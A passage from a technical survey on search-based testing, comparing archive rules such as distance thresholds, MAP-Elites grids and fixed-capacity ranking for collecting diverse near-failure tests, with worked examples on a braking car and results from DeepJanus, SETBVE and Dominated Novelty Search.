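Both standard distances put X and Z closer together because they share components 2 and 5. But the passing tests also ran those components, so sharing them is weak evidence about the fault. An and colleagues weight each shared component by one divided by the number of tests that ran it. This makes the rarer component 4 count for more and reverses the order.

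They then tried their distance on 605 sets of failing tests from Java and C programs with known faults. Their complete method, which also chose the number of groups, sorted the tests perfectly by cause in 418 of the sets. On the C programs, the distance's advantage over the alternatives was not statistically significant. The experiment assumed that every failing test has a single cause, which makes the sorting easier than it may be in practice.

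*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compares 99 ways of grouping images on which six neural networks failed. The researchers deliberately caused some of the failures by adding masks, blur, darkness and other changes, so they knew what had caused them. The best methods represented each image using features from a network trained on general photographs. With one of these methods, an average of 94 per cent of the images in a group shared a cause, and the groups captured 28 of the 29 combinations of network and cause.

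But that method produced 174 groups, or about six for each cause it found. Failures that were close together usually had the same cause, but failures that were far apart often did too. Keeping one test from each group would therefore cover nearly all the causes, but with about six tests per cause. The result also depends on the clustering algorithm, and a mask or heavy blur may be easier to recognise than a naturally occurring cause. On failures the researchers hadn't created, which they could sort only by likely cause, the average share fell to 87 per cent in the three networks they could check.

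The choice of features also mattered. Heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image or network contributed to the output, worked poorly for blur and other changes that affect the whole image. Two blurred faces could have quite different heatmaps if one also had a shadow over the eyes. Reducing the number of dimensions helped in some cases. Methods using the general-photograph features captured a median of 85 per cent of the causes with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and 55 per cent with principal component analysis or no reduction.

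Some apparent evidence for a distance measure is partly circular. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examines whether more diverse sets of images reveal more faults. It uses features from the same image network to measure diversity and to group misclassified images, which is how it estimates the number of faults. Some association is therefore likely even if the groups don't correspond to real causes. In preliminary experiments that counted misclassified images instead, diversity had no significant correlation with the error rate, although that count treats repeats of one fault as separate successes.

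Human judgements can also show how far apart two tests must be to count as different. *Dynasto* treats two failures as duplicates if the Euclidean distance between them is below a threshold, which it sets using about 100 driving scenarios that people had selected as similar or distinct.

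## Keeping tests apart with a distance threshold

A distance measures how different two tests are, but the archive also needs a rule for how different they must be. One option is a distance threshold. If a new test's distance from its nearest archive member exceeds the threshold, the test enters without competing for a place.

### DeepJanus's archive rule

DeepJanus updates its archive once at the start of the search and again in every round. It applies these steps to each pair in the population:

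1. It ignores the pair unless one input passes and the other fails.
2. It finds the nearest pair in the archive and compares the distance with the threshold, t.
3. If the distance is greater than t, the new pair enters.
4. If the distance is less than t, the two pairs compete, and the archive keeps the one whose inputs are closer together.

The table applies the steps to the braking car, with t = 0.2 and an archive that starts empty. Distances are in scaled units, so 1 m/s of speed counts as 0.05 and 1 m of gap as about 0.017.

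| New pair | Distance from nearest member | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s, gaps 24.5 and 23.5 m | archive is empty | enters |
| 17 m/s, gaps 26.7 and 26.4 m | 0.07 | replaces the 16 m/s pair, because its gaps are closer together |
| 21 m/s, gaps 39 and 37 m | 0.28 | enters |
| 21 m/s, gaps 45 and 41 m | not calculated | ignored, because both tests pass |

The pair with gaps of 39 and 37 m is the widest of the three that entered, but it had no close neighbour to compete with. Riccio and Tonella give another reason for keeping an archive. Without a record of the areas it has visited, a search for novelty can cycle between them.

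The rule can keep two pairs that mark the same point on the boundary. At 20 m/s, gaps of 60 m and 10 m form a boundary pair, and so do gaps of 35.5 m and 34.5 m. Both pairs bracket the change at 35 m. Their matching members differ by 24.5 m, so the pairs are 0.41 apart in scaled units. With t = 0.2, the rule keeps both, although the narrow pair makes the wide one redundant. Limiting the width of a pair to 1 m would exclude the wide pair from the start.

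### Published thresholds and how to choose one

Riccio and Tonella used a threshold of 4 for handwritten digits and 35 for roads. These numbers are not comparable because the digit distance compares pixels and the road distance counts weighted edits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, which fits the distances they report, changing 16 pixels from background to full ink gives a distance of 4. Shifting a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall one pixel sideways gives a distance of 6.3. If both images in a boundary pair shifted this way, the shifted pair would therefore enter the archive as a new part of the boundary, even though a person might not notice the difference.

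For choosing the value, Riccio and Tonella recommend three steps:

1. Select a random set of diverse inputs and find the smallest distance between any two of them.
2. Choose a threshold greater than that distance.
3. Run the search and adjust the threshold according to the size of the final archive.

The smallest distance between two selected inputs depends heavily on how many inputs the tester selects. Among 10 random tests of the braking car, the closest two are about 0.08 apart on average, and among 100 they are about 0.007 apart. The first two steps therefore give only a rough starting point, and the third mostly determines the threshold.

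That step can be slow, since each new threshold value requires another search. In the road experiment, one search mutated 12 pairs in each of 100 rounds, so it had to simulate at least 1,200 new roads. A faster approach is to save every boundary pair that the search finds and reapply the archive rule to them with other thresholds. This needs no new runs, but it only approximates a fresh search, because DeepJanus favors pairs that are far from the archive, and a different archive would have steered the search differently.

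An archive may also be small because the search puts too much weight on closeness within a pair. If preliminary runs return few pairs, Riccio and Tonella suggest reducing this weight, k, so that exploring new areas counts for more. The number of pairs also depends on the system being tested. With the threshold at 35, they collected 142 boundary pairs for a well-trained lane-keeping system and 229 for a poorly trained one. A threshold tuned to give a convenient number of tests for one version may therefore give a different number for the next.

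Testers can choose a threshold that keeps the archive to a size they have time to review, but tests that far apart may not differ in a way that matters to an engineer. To establish that they do, testers need labelled examples, like the scenarios that people judged similar or distinct for *Dynasto*.

### How the threshold limits the size of the archive

For a boundary that is a single curve of length L, simple geometry gives the range of possible archive sizes. Suppose that all n members lie on the curve and are more than t apart. Going from one end of the archive to the other takes n − 1 steps between neighbours. Each step covers more than t of the curve, because a path along the curve can't be shorter than a straight line. The steps together can't exceed L, so (n − 1)t < L, and therefore

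n < L/t + 1

A minimum applies once the archive is full, meaning that every point on the curve is within t of a member and no further test can enter without competing. Each member accounts for about t of the curve on either side, or 2t in total. It takes at least L/(2t) members to account for the whole curve, so

n ≥ L/(2t), approximately

In scaled units, the braking car's boundary is about 1.29 long.

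| Threshold | Fewest members in a full archive | Most members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 65 | 129 |

The four near-failures in the opening example, at 8, 12, 16 and 24 m/s, are all more than 0.2 apart. They leave a space between 16 and 24 m/s, so a test at 20 m/s with a gap of 35 m could still enter the archive. The archive would then be full, with five members.

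On this curve, halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of members. If the boundary is a surface, halving the threshold shrinks the area each member covers to a quarter, so the number roughly quadruples. On a boundary with d dimensions, halving the threshold multiplies the number by about 2 to the power d. A system with ten inputs usually has a nine-dimensional boundary, so the factor is about 512.

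Each archive member takes at least one test run, and a boundary pair takes two. Suppose an archive has 20 members for a system with four inputs, and so a three-dimensional boundary. Halving the threshold makes room for about 160 members, and halving it again makes room for about 1,280. A budget of 800 tests couldn't fill an archive that large, even if every test landed on the boundary and was far enough from the others to be kept. Once the threshold is that small, the budget determines the archive's size, and the threshold does little more than exclude near-copies.

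The relevant number of dimensions depends on what the distance compares. Q-DEG varies 25 parameters but reduces each environment to two numbers. Tests described by two numbers cover at most an area, so halving a threshold on that distance would multiply the number of places by no more than about four. Without such a reduction, the threshold is hard to set, because random tests with 25 scaled inputs are nearly all about 2 apart. A threshold of 1 would admit nearly all of them, and a threshold of 3 would admit hardly any after the first.

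### When competition brings members too close together

The calculation assumes that archive members stay more than t apart. DeepJanus's rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose t = 1, the archive has members at positions 0 and 1.2 along a boundary, and a new candidate is at 0.5. Its nearest member, at 0, is within the threshold, so only the narrower pair stays. If that is the candidate, the archive then has members at 0.5 and 1.2, only 0.7 apart.

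More replacements can push the archive above the formula's limit. If a better pair at 0.84 replaces the one at 0.5, and a still better pair at 1.01 replaces that one, the members are at 1.01 and 1.2. Position 0 is now more than 1 from any member, so a new pair can enter there without competing, and another can enter at 2.3. The archive then has four members, two of them nearly identical, although a boundary of length 2.3 should hold at most three with t = 1.

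*Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) prevents this with an additional check. Its method was designed for collections of robot behaviours and uses an unstructured archive, meaning one without cells. As in DeepJanus, a candidate enters if it is farther than the threshold from its nearest member. A closer candidate can replace that member only if its second-nearest member is also beyond the threshold. In the example, the archive rejects the candidate at 0.5 because it is only 0.7 from the member at 1.2. It would accept a better candidate at 0.1, which is 1.1 from the member at 1.2.

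The check preserves the separation because, when the candidate replaces its nearest member, its closest remaining neighbour is the former second-nearest member, which is more than t away. The distances between the other members do not change. The disadvantage is that the archive may reject a much better test because of its position, which makes a tightly packed archive harder to improve. For example, with t = 1 and members at 0 and 1.2, a candidate between them can replace a member only if it is less than 0.2 from that member.

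*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes unstructured archives by going directly from the threshold to the comparison of scores, so a tester who built an archive from that description alone would leave out the check. The tester can easily detect the omission by calculating the distance between every pair of members in the final archive and looking for any below t.

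Cully and Demiris also changed how a candidate wins its place. They compare its quality, Q, and its novelty, N, which is its average distance from several nearest members. A new test x₁ replaces an existing test x₂ if it meets three conditions:

- N(x₁) ≥ (1 − ε) N(x₂)
- Q(x₁) ≥ (1 − ε) Q(x₂)
- (N(x₁) − N(x₂)) Q(x₂) > −(Q(x₁) − Q(x₂)) N(x₂)

The first two conditions allow the new test to be worse on either score by up to a fraction ε. The last requires the percentage gain on one score to exceed the percentage loss on the other. With ε = 0.1, a test with 5 per cent less novelty and 8 per cent more quality wins, but it would lose with only 2 per cent more quality. A test with 15 per cent less novelty loses however high its quality.

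These formulas work only if both scores are positive. If a tester used the negative of the pair's width as the quality score, greater novelty would count against a candidate in the last condition. One divided by the width would be a suitable positive score.

Including novelty protects the ends of the boundary. Cully and Demiris describe an earlier algorithm in which good tests near the middle replaced those at the edges, so the collection gradually covered less. DeepJanus compares only widths when pairs compete, so it could have the same problem. Suppose the braking car's archive has a pair at 25 m/s, the top of the speed range, and the search finds a narrower pair at 23 m/s. The two are about 0.15 apart, so with t = 0.2 the new pair replaces the old one and the archive no longer reaches the top speed. Another pair at 25 m/s can then enter only if it is narrower still, or if later replacements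 leave more space there.

The same earlier algorithm admitted tests based on their average distance from the archive's members, so it let in near-copies. If the members are at 0, 3 and 6, a candidate at 0.01 is about 3 away from them on average. It would pass a threshold of 1 even though it is almost identical to the member at 0. DeepJanus and the newer method avoid this by using only the distance to the nearest member.

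In their robot experiments, Cully and Demiris found that the new archive matched a grid in coverage and quality. They also acknowledge that spacing tests evenly may hinder novelty search. When tests accumulate in explored areas, the novelty scores keep changing, which pushes the search elsewhere. They suggest using two archives, one that guides the search and can become crowded, and one that keeps its members apart and is given to the user.

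### Dependence on the order of arrival

The same tests can produce different archives if they arrive in a different order. Suppose a search on the braking car finds equally narrow boundary pairs at 10, 12 and 14 m/s, and the threshold t is 0.2. The pairs at 10 and 14 m/s are 0.24 apart, but each is only about 0.12 from the pair at 12 m/s. If the middle pair arrives first, the other two are too close to be added alongside it and not narrow enough to replace it, so the archive has one member. If the middle pair arrives last, the archive already has the other two and keeps both.

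The effect was stronger in the original version of novelty search with local competition. According to Cully and Demiris, its archive kept the first solution it found of each type and never replaced it with a better one. DeepJanus allows later improvements, but the positions of the early members still affect which tests can enter. This is one reason a full archive for the braking car can have from four to seven members with the same threshold.

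A tester can remove much of the dependence on arrival order by saving all the boundary pairs during the search and sorting them from narrowest to widest afterward. The tester then goes down the list and keeps each pair that is more than t from every pair already kept. Except when pairs tie in width, their arrival order doesn't affect the result. Every discarded pair is within t of a kept pair that is at least as narrow. This procedure can also combine several searches, but it can't recover parts of the boundary that none of them reached.

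### Thresholds that adapt during the search

A fixed threshold is impractical if the distance changes during the search. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) addresses this problem in AURORA, a method that finds diverse robot behaviours. A neural network compresses the robot's sensor data into a short descriptor, and AURORA retrains the network as new behaviours arrive. After retraining, two behaviours that were 1 apart might be 5 apart. The user therefore chooses a target archive size, and AURORA adjusts the threshold to reach it.

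Grillotti and Cully compared two ways of making the adjustment. One is based on the volume that the archive occupies:

t = D / (K × N)^(1/n)

D is the largest distance between archive members, N is the target size, n is the number of dimensions, and K is a constant that the user tunes. If K is 1, a target of 10,000 members gives a threshold of D/100 in two dimensions and about D/2.5 in ten. In the ten-dimensional case, a new behaviour has to be about two-fifths of the archive's width away from its nearest neighbour.

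The formula assumes that behaviours are spread evenly. Errors in the threshold also have a much larger effect in many dimensions. A threshold that is 10 per cent too high reduces the number of places by about 17 per cent in two dimensions and by about 61 per cent in ten. In the experiments, the archive's size became unstable above four dimensions. In one task it fell almost to zero. In the other two, the threshold appeared to alternate between being so low that many behaviours entered the archive and so high that the next update removed them.

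The other method reacts to the archive's current size:

new t = t × (1 + K × (current size − target size))

Here K controls how strongly the threshold reacts to the archive's size. The threshold rises when the archive is too large, so that fewer tests can enter, and falls when it is too small. This adjustment kept the archive near its target size for every number of dimensions that Grillotti and Cully tried.

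Raising the threshold doesn't remove existing members, even if they are now too close together. AURORA therefore periodically empties the archive and refills it by offering the members back under the new threshold. The timing of refills matters because the threshold keeps changing between them. Suppose a braking archive has 14 members, a target of 10, a threshold of 0.08 and K = 0.01. The threshold rises by 4 per cent per round while the archive stays at 14. After 10 rounds it is 0.12, and a refill leaves at most 11 members. After 50 rounds it is 0.57, and a refill leaves at most three. Grillotti and Cully saw the same kind of loss when they refilled the archive every 500 rounds, and those searches ended with lower coverage than searches that refilled it every 10 rounds.

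Refilling uses stored results and needs no new rollouts, but the tests it removes may have taken many rollouts to find. A tester can save them separately in case the threshold falls again. The AURORA experiments used target sizes of 5,000 or 10,000 members, far more than most engineers could review. In an archive of 20, adding one test changes the size by 5 per cent, so the threshold may fluctuate more.

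With an adaptive threshold, two archives with the same target size will end up about the same size even if one boundary is much longer than the other. Their final thresholds are then more informative than their sizes, since a larger threshold at the same size means the tests are more widely spread.

### Signs of a poor threshold

If the threshold is too high, the archive stops growing early in the search, and almost every later boundary test can enter only by replacing an existing member. For the braking car, a threshold of 0.5 leaves room for at most three tests, which is too few to show where the defective range begins. If the threshold is too low, the archive keeps growing until the budget runs out, and neighbouring tests look alike. At 0.01, neighbours on the braking curve may differ by less than 0.2 m/s. Grillotti and Cully add that a very large archive slows the search because each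 new candidate requires more distance calculations.

An archive may be small because the threshold is too high or because the search found only part of the boundary. Reapplying the archive rule to the saved pairs at half the threshold can help to distinguish these cases. If the archive gains many members, the original threshold was excluding distinct tests. If its size hardly changes, the search found few distinct tests, and lowering the threshold alone won't help.

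Some testers prefer to avoid choosing a distance threshold. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed a tool called SEDE to explain why neural networks fail on images from cameras inside cars (*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, 2022). SEDE groups the failing images by likely cause, generates varied simulated images for each group, and then learns rules that describe the unsafe conditions, such as a head turned beyond a certain angle.

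Fahmy and colleagues considered a DeepJanus-style archive for generating the images but expected its distance threshold to be hard to set. If the value were too low, many images would be alike and the rules would describe only part of a group. If it were too high, there would be too few images to learn accurate rules. Finding a suitable value would take several searches, which they would have to repeat for every group because a simulator produces some kinds of image more easily than others. A threshold of zero would avoid the tuning but would admit any image that isn't identical to an existing member. Building an archive of 10,000 such images would take about 50 million distance calculations if each new image were compared with all the earlier ones.

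Their alternative, a search algorithm called PaiR, uses neither an archive nor a threshold. It found more diverse images than a DeepJanus-style search and covered more of the groups. But they ran the DeepJanus-style search with a threshold of zero, so the comparison doesn't show whether PaiR would also outperform a search with a well-chosen threshold. Their objection about the effort required matters most when a tester needs many separate archives. For a single archive, the tester can try other thresholds on the saved tests before running another search.

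## Limiting the archive by cells or by capacity

A distance threshold sets how far apart the archive's tests must be, but not how many it can hold. Two other kinds of archive limit the number of tests. One divides the descriptor space into cells and keeps one test in each. The other has a fixed capacity, ranks all the candidates together and drops the lowest-ranked.

### One test per cell

MAP-Elites uses cells. For the braking car, suppose that the descriptor is the speed and the gap, and that the tester cuts each range into ten equal parts. This gives 100 cells, each covering 2 m/s of speed and 6 m of gap. Two divisions, rounded down, give the position of a test's cell:

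column = ⌊(v − 5)/2⌋ and row = ⌊g/6⌋

The search starts from random tests and then repeatedly mutates a test from one of the filled cells. Suppose the quality score is higher for margins closer to zero, and the cell in column 5, row 4 holds the test v = 16, g = 27, which has a margin of +3 m. A mutation to g = 24.1 stays in the same cell and has a margin of +0.1 m, so it replaces its parent. A further mutation to v = 18.2, g = 29 has a margin of −0.8 m, which is further from zero, but it falls in a different cell, in column 6, and enters the archive if that cell is empty. The search compares each new test with at most one other, so a large archive doesn't slow it down.

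The failure boundary crosses 18 of the 100 cells, and only those 18 can hold a test within 0.5 m of it. The other 82 fill up too. For example, the cell for speeds of 5 to 7 m/s and gaps of 54 to 60 m can only hold tests that pass by more than 47 m. The tester therefore has to apply the near-failure rule to the finished grid, which leaves at most 18 tests. In a 20 × 20 grid, the boundary crosses 33 of the 400 cells, and another 8 are close enough to hold a test within 0.5 m of it. At most 41 tests would remain, which is only a little more than twice as many near-failures from four times as many cells.

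A grid doesn't keep tests a minimum distance apart. The tests v = 8.9, g = 9.4 and v = 9.1, g = 9.7 are within a few centimetres of the boundary and only 0.01 apart in scaled units, but they fall in separate cells because a grid line runs between them at 9 m/s. Near-failures at 7.1 and 8.9 m/s are about nine times as far apart, but they share a cell, so the archive can keep only one. A tester who wants to remove near-copies can apply a distance threshold to the finished grid.

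Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, describe further problems with grids. The tester has to know the descriptor's range in advance, and often learns it only by experiment. Some cells may be impossible to fill, such as those for places an obstacle stops a robot from reaching. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of descriptors. At ten divisions each, two descriptors give 100 cells and four give 10,000. One of their maze tasks describes a robot's path by 30 positions, or 60 coordinates, so even two divisions per coordinate would give more than a billion billion cells. A common alternative spreads a chosen number of centres over the descriptor space and assigns each test to the nearest one. This fixes the number of cells however many descriptors there are, but the tester still has to know the range in advance.

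### Feature maps and the choice of quality score

Cells are most useful when an engineer can interpret their position. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) presents a MAP-Elites tool that produces feature maps for the same two systems as DeepJanus, the digit classifier and the lane-keeping car. In one map for digits, the axes measure how bold and how broken up the strokes are, and each filled cell shows an image that the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies.

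To choose the features, three of the researchers looked at handwritten digits and named four ways in which they differed: boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They rated 630 images in total, then looked for a formula for each feature that agreed with the ratings. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, and the total distance between separate parts of the digit correlated with discontinuity at 0.90. They left out smoothness because the best formula reached a correlation of only 0.05 and the raters often disagreed. For roads, they used features such as the number of turns and the sharpest bend, and described how the car drove by its average distance from the lane's centre and how much its steering angle varied.

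DeepHyperion extends its map whenever a test falls outside it, instead of setting the range in advance. It finds a test's cell number for each feature by multiplying the feature's value by a constant and rounding down. After the search, it can rescale the map to a chosen number of cells, which makes maps from different runs comparable.

For each cell, the tool also records what share of all the inputs it generated failed. Zohdinasab and colleagues call a combination of features highly failure-prone if this share exceeds 80 per cent and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a cell where every input failed needs at least eight inputs to qualify. Many of the inputs are mutations of tests that had already failed, so the share may differ from the failure rate in use.

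DeepHyperion uses the margin as its quality score, and lower is better. Each cell therefore keeps its most severe failure, or the input that came closest to failing if none failed. Like Nikolaidis's archive of robot scenarios, the map collects the worst outcomes, so the search replaces a slight failure when it finds a worse one in the same cell.

In the braking-car example, one cell covers speeds of 23 to 25 m/s and gaps of 42 to 48 m. A search for the lowest margin in that cell moves towards v = 25, g = 42, which fails by 9.6 m. A search for the margin closest to zero might keep v = 23.5, g = 46.3, which passes by 3 cm. If a perfect search minimised the margin in all 100 cells, none would hold a test within 0.5 m of the boundary. To collect near-failures, the tester should score each test by −|m|, or score each boundary pair by how close its two members are.

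### SETBVE: a grid of boundary pairs

SETBVE applies the grid to ordinary software and stores pairs of inputs. *SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2026) compares the tool with AutoBVA, which comes from *Automated black-box boundary value detection*. Both tools score a pair by the program derivative, the ratio of output distance to input distance. AutoBVA looks for the highest-scoring pairs overall, whereas SETBVE looks for the best pair in each cell.

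Four descriptors determine a pair's cell:

- the number of inputs in the pair that cause an error (0, 1 or 2)
- the total length of the inputs when written as text
- the variance of those lengths
- the difference in length between the two outputs or, for programs that return categories, the particular combination of categories

These descriptors need no knowledge of the program, but they can merge boundaries that a tester would want to see separately. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* gives the example of the step from 28 to 29 February in 2021 and in 2022. Both pairs cross from a valid date to an error at the end of the same month, so a tester gains little from having both. SETBVE's descriptors put them in one cell, as intended. But the step from 30 to 31 April 2021 has the same text lengths and also produces one error, so it competes for the same cell, although it tests the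 length of a different month. Adding the month as a descriptor would separate the April and February boundaries.

During the search, the Sampler generates random pairs of inputs and offers them to the grid. The Explorer picks a pair from the grid, replaces one of its inputs with a point between the two, shifts one value by a small random step, and offers the result back. Akbarova (2026) illustrates this in *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* with a function that reports whether a point lies inside a region. The Sampler finds the points (10, 15), which is inside, and (10, 1), which is outside. The Explorer moves the second point to (10, 9), which is still outside. The outputs are the same, but the distance between the inputs has fallen from 14 to 6, so the program derivative more than doubles and the new pair replaces the old one.

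The Explorer can choose which pair to mutate in three ways: uniformly at random, with a preference for high program derivatives, or with a preference for high curiosity scores. A pair's curiosity score rises by 1 when one of its mutated copies enters the grid and falls by 0.5 when one doesn't. Selecting by curiosity therefore favours pairs that have recently produced new entries in the grid.

The Tracer fills in detail that the grid is too coarse to hold. It takes the 100 best pairs, with quotas that favour changes between two valid outputs and changes from a valid output to an error, and searches a small region around each for 30 more pairs. When it mutates one of these, it scores the new pair together with another chosen at random from the 30:

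score = W × (sum of the two program derivatives) + distance between the two pairs

W is the largest possible distance in the region, so the two terms are on a similar scale. The first term rewards narrow pairs, and the second spreads them along the boundary. The Tracer adds its finds to the final list without putting them in the grid, so they don't compete for cells.

### SETBVE against AutoBVA

The first experiments, in 2025, covered ten functions that take whole numbers, with 20 runs of each method. The table gives average results after 600 seconds for four of the functions. For SETBVE, it shows the configuration with the highest coverage on each function.

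| Function | Coverage, AutoBVA | Coverage, SETBVE | Quality, AutoBVA | Quality, SETBVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bytecount | 58% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| circle (is a point inside?) | 36% | 72% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| body mass index category | 3% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| date | 5% | 80% | 0.96 | 0.24 |

Coverage is the number of cells a method filled divided by the number that any method filled in any run, counting only pairs with relatively high program derivatives. Quality is a pair's program derivative divided by the highest one seen in the same cell. A pair would have a quality of 0.24 if its inputs were about four times as far apart as those of the best pair with the same two outputs. SETBVE thus found many more kinds of boundary for the date function but located most of them imprecisely. For a function that runs in microseconds, a tester can bring the inputs of such a pair closer together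 afterwards by repeatedly testing a point between them.

More time helped SETBVE much more than AutoBVA. On the body mass index function, the SETBVE configuration in the table reached 41 per cent coverage after 30 seconds and 80 per cent after 600 seconds, while AutoBVA went from 2 to 3 per cent. In the journal version, which extended the comparison to 30 functions, Akbarova and colleagues report coverage gains of up to 90 percentage points.

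Part of SETBVE's advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. The cells are SETBVE's own, and AutoBVA was not designed to fill them. The two tools also used different output distances, although SETBVE still had higher coverage when it used AutoBVA's distance. In the date function, only SETBVE found the boundaries at the ends of January, April, July and December, and only AutoBVA found those at the ends of March, June and October. Akbarova points out that nobody knows how many boundaries such a function has, so the measures can only rank methods against each other. She also doesn't test whether the extra pairs reveal more faults.

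Some of the extra cells are also of doubtful value. The circle function raises an error at the origin and returns "out" for any point more than 80 units away. SETBVE stored the points (0, 0) and (1, 80) as a pair because one gives an error, the other gives "out", and no closer pair has that combination. The circle's whole interior lies between them, so, like the braking test that passes with 47 m to spare, the pair doesn't mark a place where a small change of input matters. A limit on the distance between paired points would remove it.

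On the date and circle functions, the simplest configuration, the Sampler alone, had higher coverage than any version that also used the Explorer. It did well largely because it varied the number of binary digits in the integers it picked, which produced both small and large numbers. About 99 per cent of uniformly random 64-bit integers have 18 or 19 digits, so they almost never make a plausible date or height. A version that sampled uniformly filled none of the counted cells for the date and body mass index functions. A tester should therefore try a grid with well-chosen random inputs before adding a more elaborate search.

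The Tracer hardly changed either measure, mainly because most of its pairs belonged to cells that were already full. Plots of the circle and body mass index functions show that it filled gaps along the boundaries, but the study had no numerical measure of this.

### Ranking all candidates for a fixed number of places

If engineers can review only 20 tests, the tester can simply give the archive 20 places. Ranking the candidates by quality alone would tend to fill those places with near-copies of the best test. Dominated Novelty Search, the method that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose, ranks each test by its distance from tests that are better than it. For test i, it finds the k nearest tests with higher quality, j₁ to jₖ, and averages their distances:

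rank score of i = (d(i, j₁) + … + d(i, jₖ)) / k

If fewer than k tests are better, the average covers only those. A test that no other test beats gets an infinite score, so the best test always stays. In each round, the method pools the archive with the new candidates, recalculates all the scores, and keeps as many of the top scorers as the archive can hold. A test can therefore stay either because it is good or because it differs enough from the tests that are better.

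The table applies the formula to six braking tests, with k = 2 and an archive capacity of four. Quality is −|m|, and distances are in scaled units.

| Test | Size of margin (m) | Rank score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 16, g = 24.1 | 0.1 | infinite | stays |
| v = 24, g = 47.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | stays |
| v = 10, g = 50 | 38.8 | 0.52 | stays |
| v = 8, g = 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 | stays |
| v = 12, g = 14.7 | 0.3 | 0.24 | dropped |
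| v = 16.4, g = 25.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | dropped |

The last test loses its place because it is almost a copy of the first, which is what the tester wants. But the test at v = 10, g = 50 keeps its place, even though it passes with almost 39 m to spare, because it is far from all the better tests and the formula doesn't measure how much better they are. It displaces a real near-failure at 12 m/s, which would stay if the tester admitted only tests with margins of 0.5 m or less. Early in a search there may be too few such tests to fill the archive, so the tester could start with a higher limit and lower it later.

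Tied quality scores can also distort the ranking. Q-DEG, the method for robot models, runs each environment four times, so its scores can only be 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Every environment at 75 per cent would get an infinite rank score, even if several were copies of one another. A later version of the formula also counts tests of equal quality, which penalises the copies. But if the two best tests are identical and no other test equals them in quality, each is at distance zero from the other and both fall to the bottom of the ranking. Adding a small difference in quality to break ties prevents both problems.

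If the number of tests is fixed, their spacing depends on the length of the boundary. Eight tests spread evenly over the braking curve, with one at each end, are about 0.18 apart along it. With four tests the spacing is 0.43, and with 16 it is 0.09. If the boundary were twice as long, the same eight tests would be about 0.37 apart, but the tester couldn't tell this from the archive's size. The tester should therefore report the distance between neighbouring tests along with their number. The ranking doesn't guarantee even spacing, because it uses only distances to better tests.

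Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that walk or find their way through a maze, with ten runs per task. In three walking tasks, the method covered more behaviours than an archive with a distance threshold, even though they had tuned the threshold for each task. It also beat MAP-Elites in the two walking tasks where some behaviours were impossible, and roughly matched it in the third, where the possible behaviours filled the grid well. In the maze, the method beat MAP-Elites at every number of descriptors they tried. However, these tasks reward good performance, and none involves searching for tests near a failure boundary.

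### What changes with the number of places

An archive with more places usually replaces a smaller share of its members in each round. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, examined how this turnover relates to which members last. They ran Dominated Novelty Search with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 places, always with 256 new candidates per round, so the smallest archive received one candidate per place in each round and the largest one per 16 places.

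They asked which properties of a parent predict whether its offspring enter the archive, and which predict whether the offspring are still there 1,000 rounds later. The same property often predicted these two outcomes in opposite directions. One example was lineage depth, the number of mutations between the parent and its first ancestor. In archives with 1,024 places, offspring of parents with longer lineages tended to enter less easily but were more likely to last. The link between longer lineages and survival was stronger in larger archives. On a simulated four-legged robot, its strength rose from 0.097 with 256 places to 0.198 with 4,096, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 0.5 is perfect prediction.

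Knowing this did not help them choose better parents. Favouring parents with either long or short lineages gave no better results than choosing at random. A moderate preference for high-quality parents made no difference, but a strong one reduced the archive's total quality by 44 per cent with 1,024 places and by 64 per cent with 4,096. In the larger archive, coverage fell from nearly 100 to 52 per cent while the best individual stayed about as good, so the loss was in diversity. Picking parents uniformly at random is a sensible default for a tester with no evidence to the contrary.

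Changing the ranking rule didn't help either. Calamita and colleagues included each candidate's distance from a record of earlier candidates in the ranking, and the results got worse as they gave that distance more weight. At full weight, total quality was 22 to 39 per cent lower.

It is unclear how far these results apply to safety testing. The search for varied failures motivated the study, but its experiments used three standard benchmarks (a robot arm and two walking robots) and no safety tests. Even its smallest archive had far more places than an engineer is likely to review. Changing the capacity also changed the number of candidates per place and how much of the behaviour space the archive could cover, so Calamita and colleagues don't claim that turnover alone caused the differences.

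With a threshold, a test can be replaced only by a similar test, and with a grid, only by one in the same cell. A shared ranking canE remove a test in any round because of a new test elsewhere, as happened to the near-failure at 12 m/s in the example. A test that took many rollouts to confirm may be lost this way, which is another reason to save every near-failure separately.

### Choosing a rule

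The choice depends mainly on what the tester already knows: how different two tests must be, which features matter, or how many tests people can review.

| Rule | The tester fixes | The search determines | Suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold | the distance at which a new test no longer has to compete | the number of tests | labelled examples show how far apart distinct tests are | more tests than people can review |
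| Grid | the features and the size of the cells | how many cells hold near-failures | two or three features mean something to engineers and have known ranges | near-copies on either side of a grid line, and cells far from the boundary |
| Capacity | the largest number of tests | the spacing between tests | review time is limited, or the descriptor's range is unknown | isolated tests that aren't near failure, and the loss of useful ones |

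## Running the search within a test budget

An archive rule only determines which tests to keep. The search has to generate candidates, move them towards the failure boundary and spread them along it, and every candidate requires at least one run.

### DeepJanus's search loop

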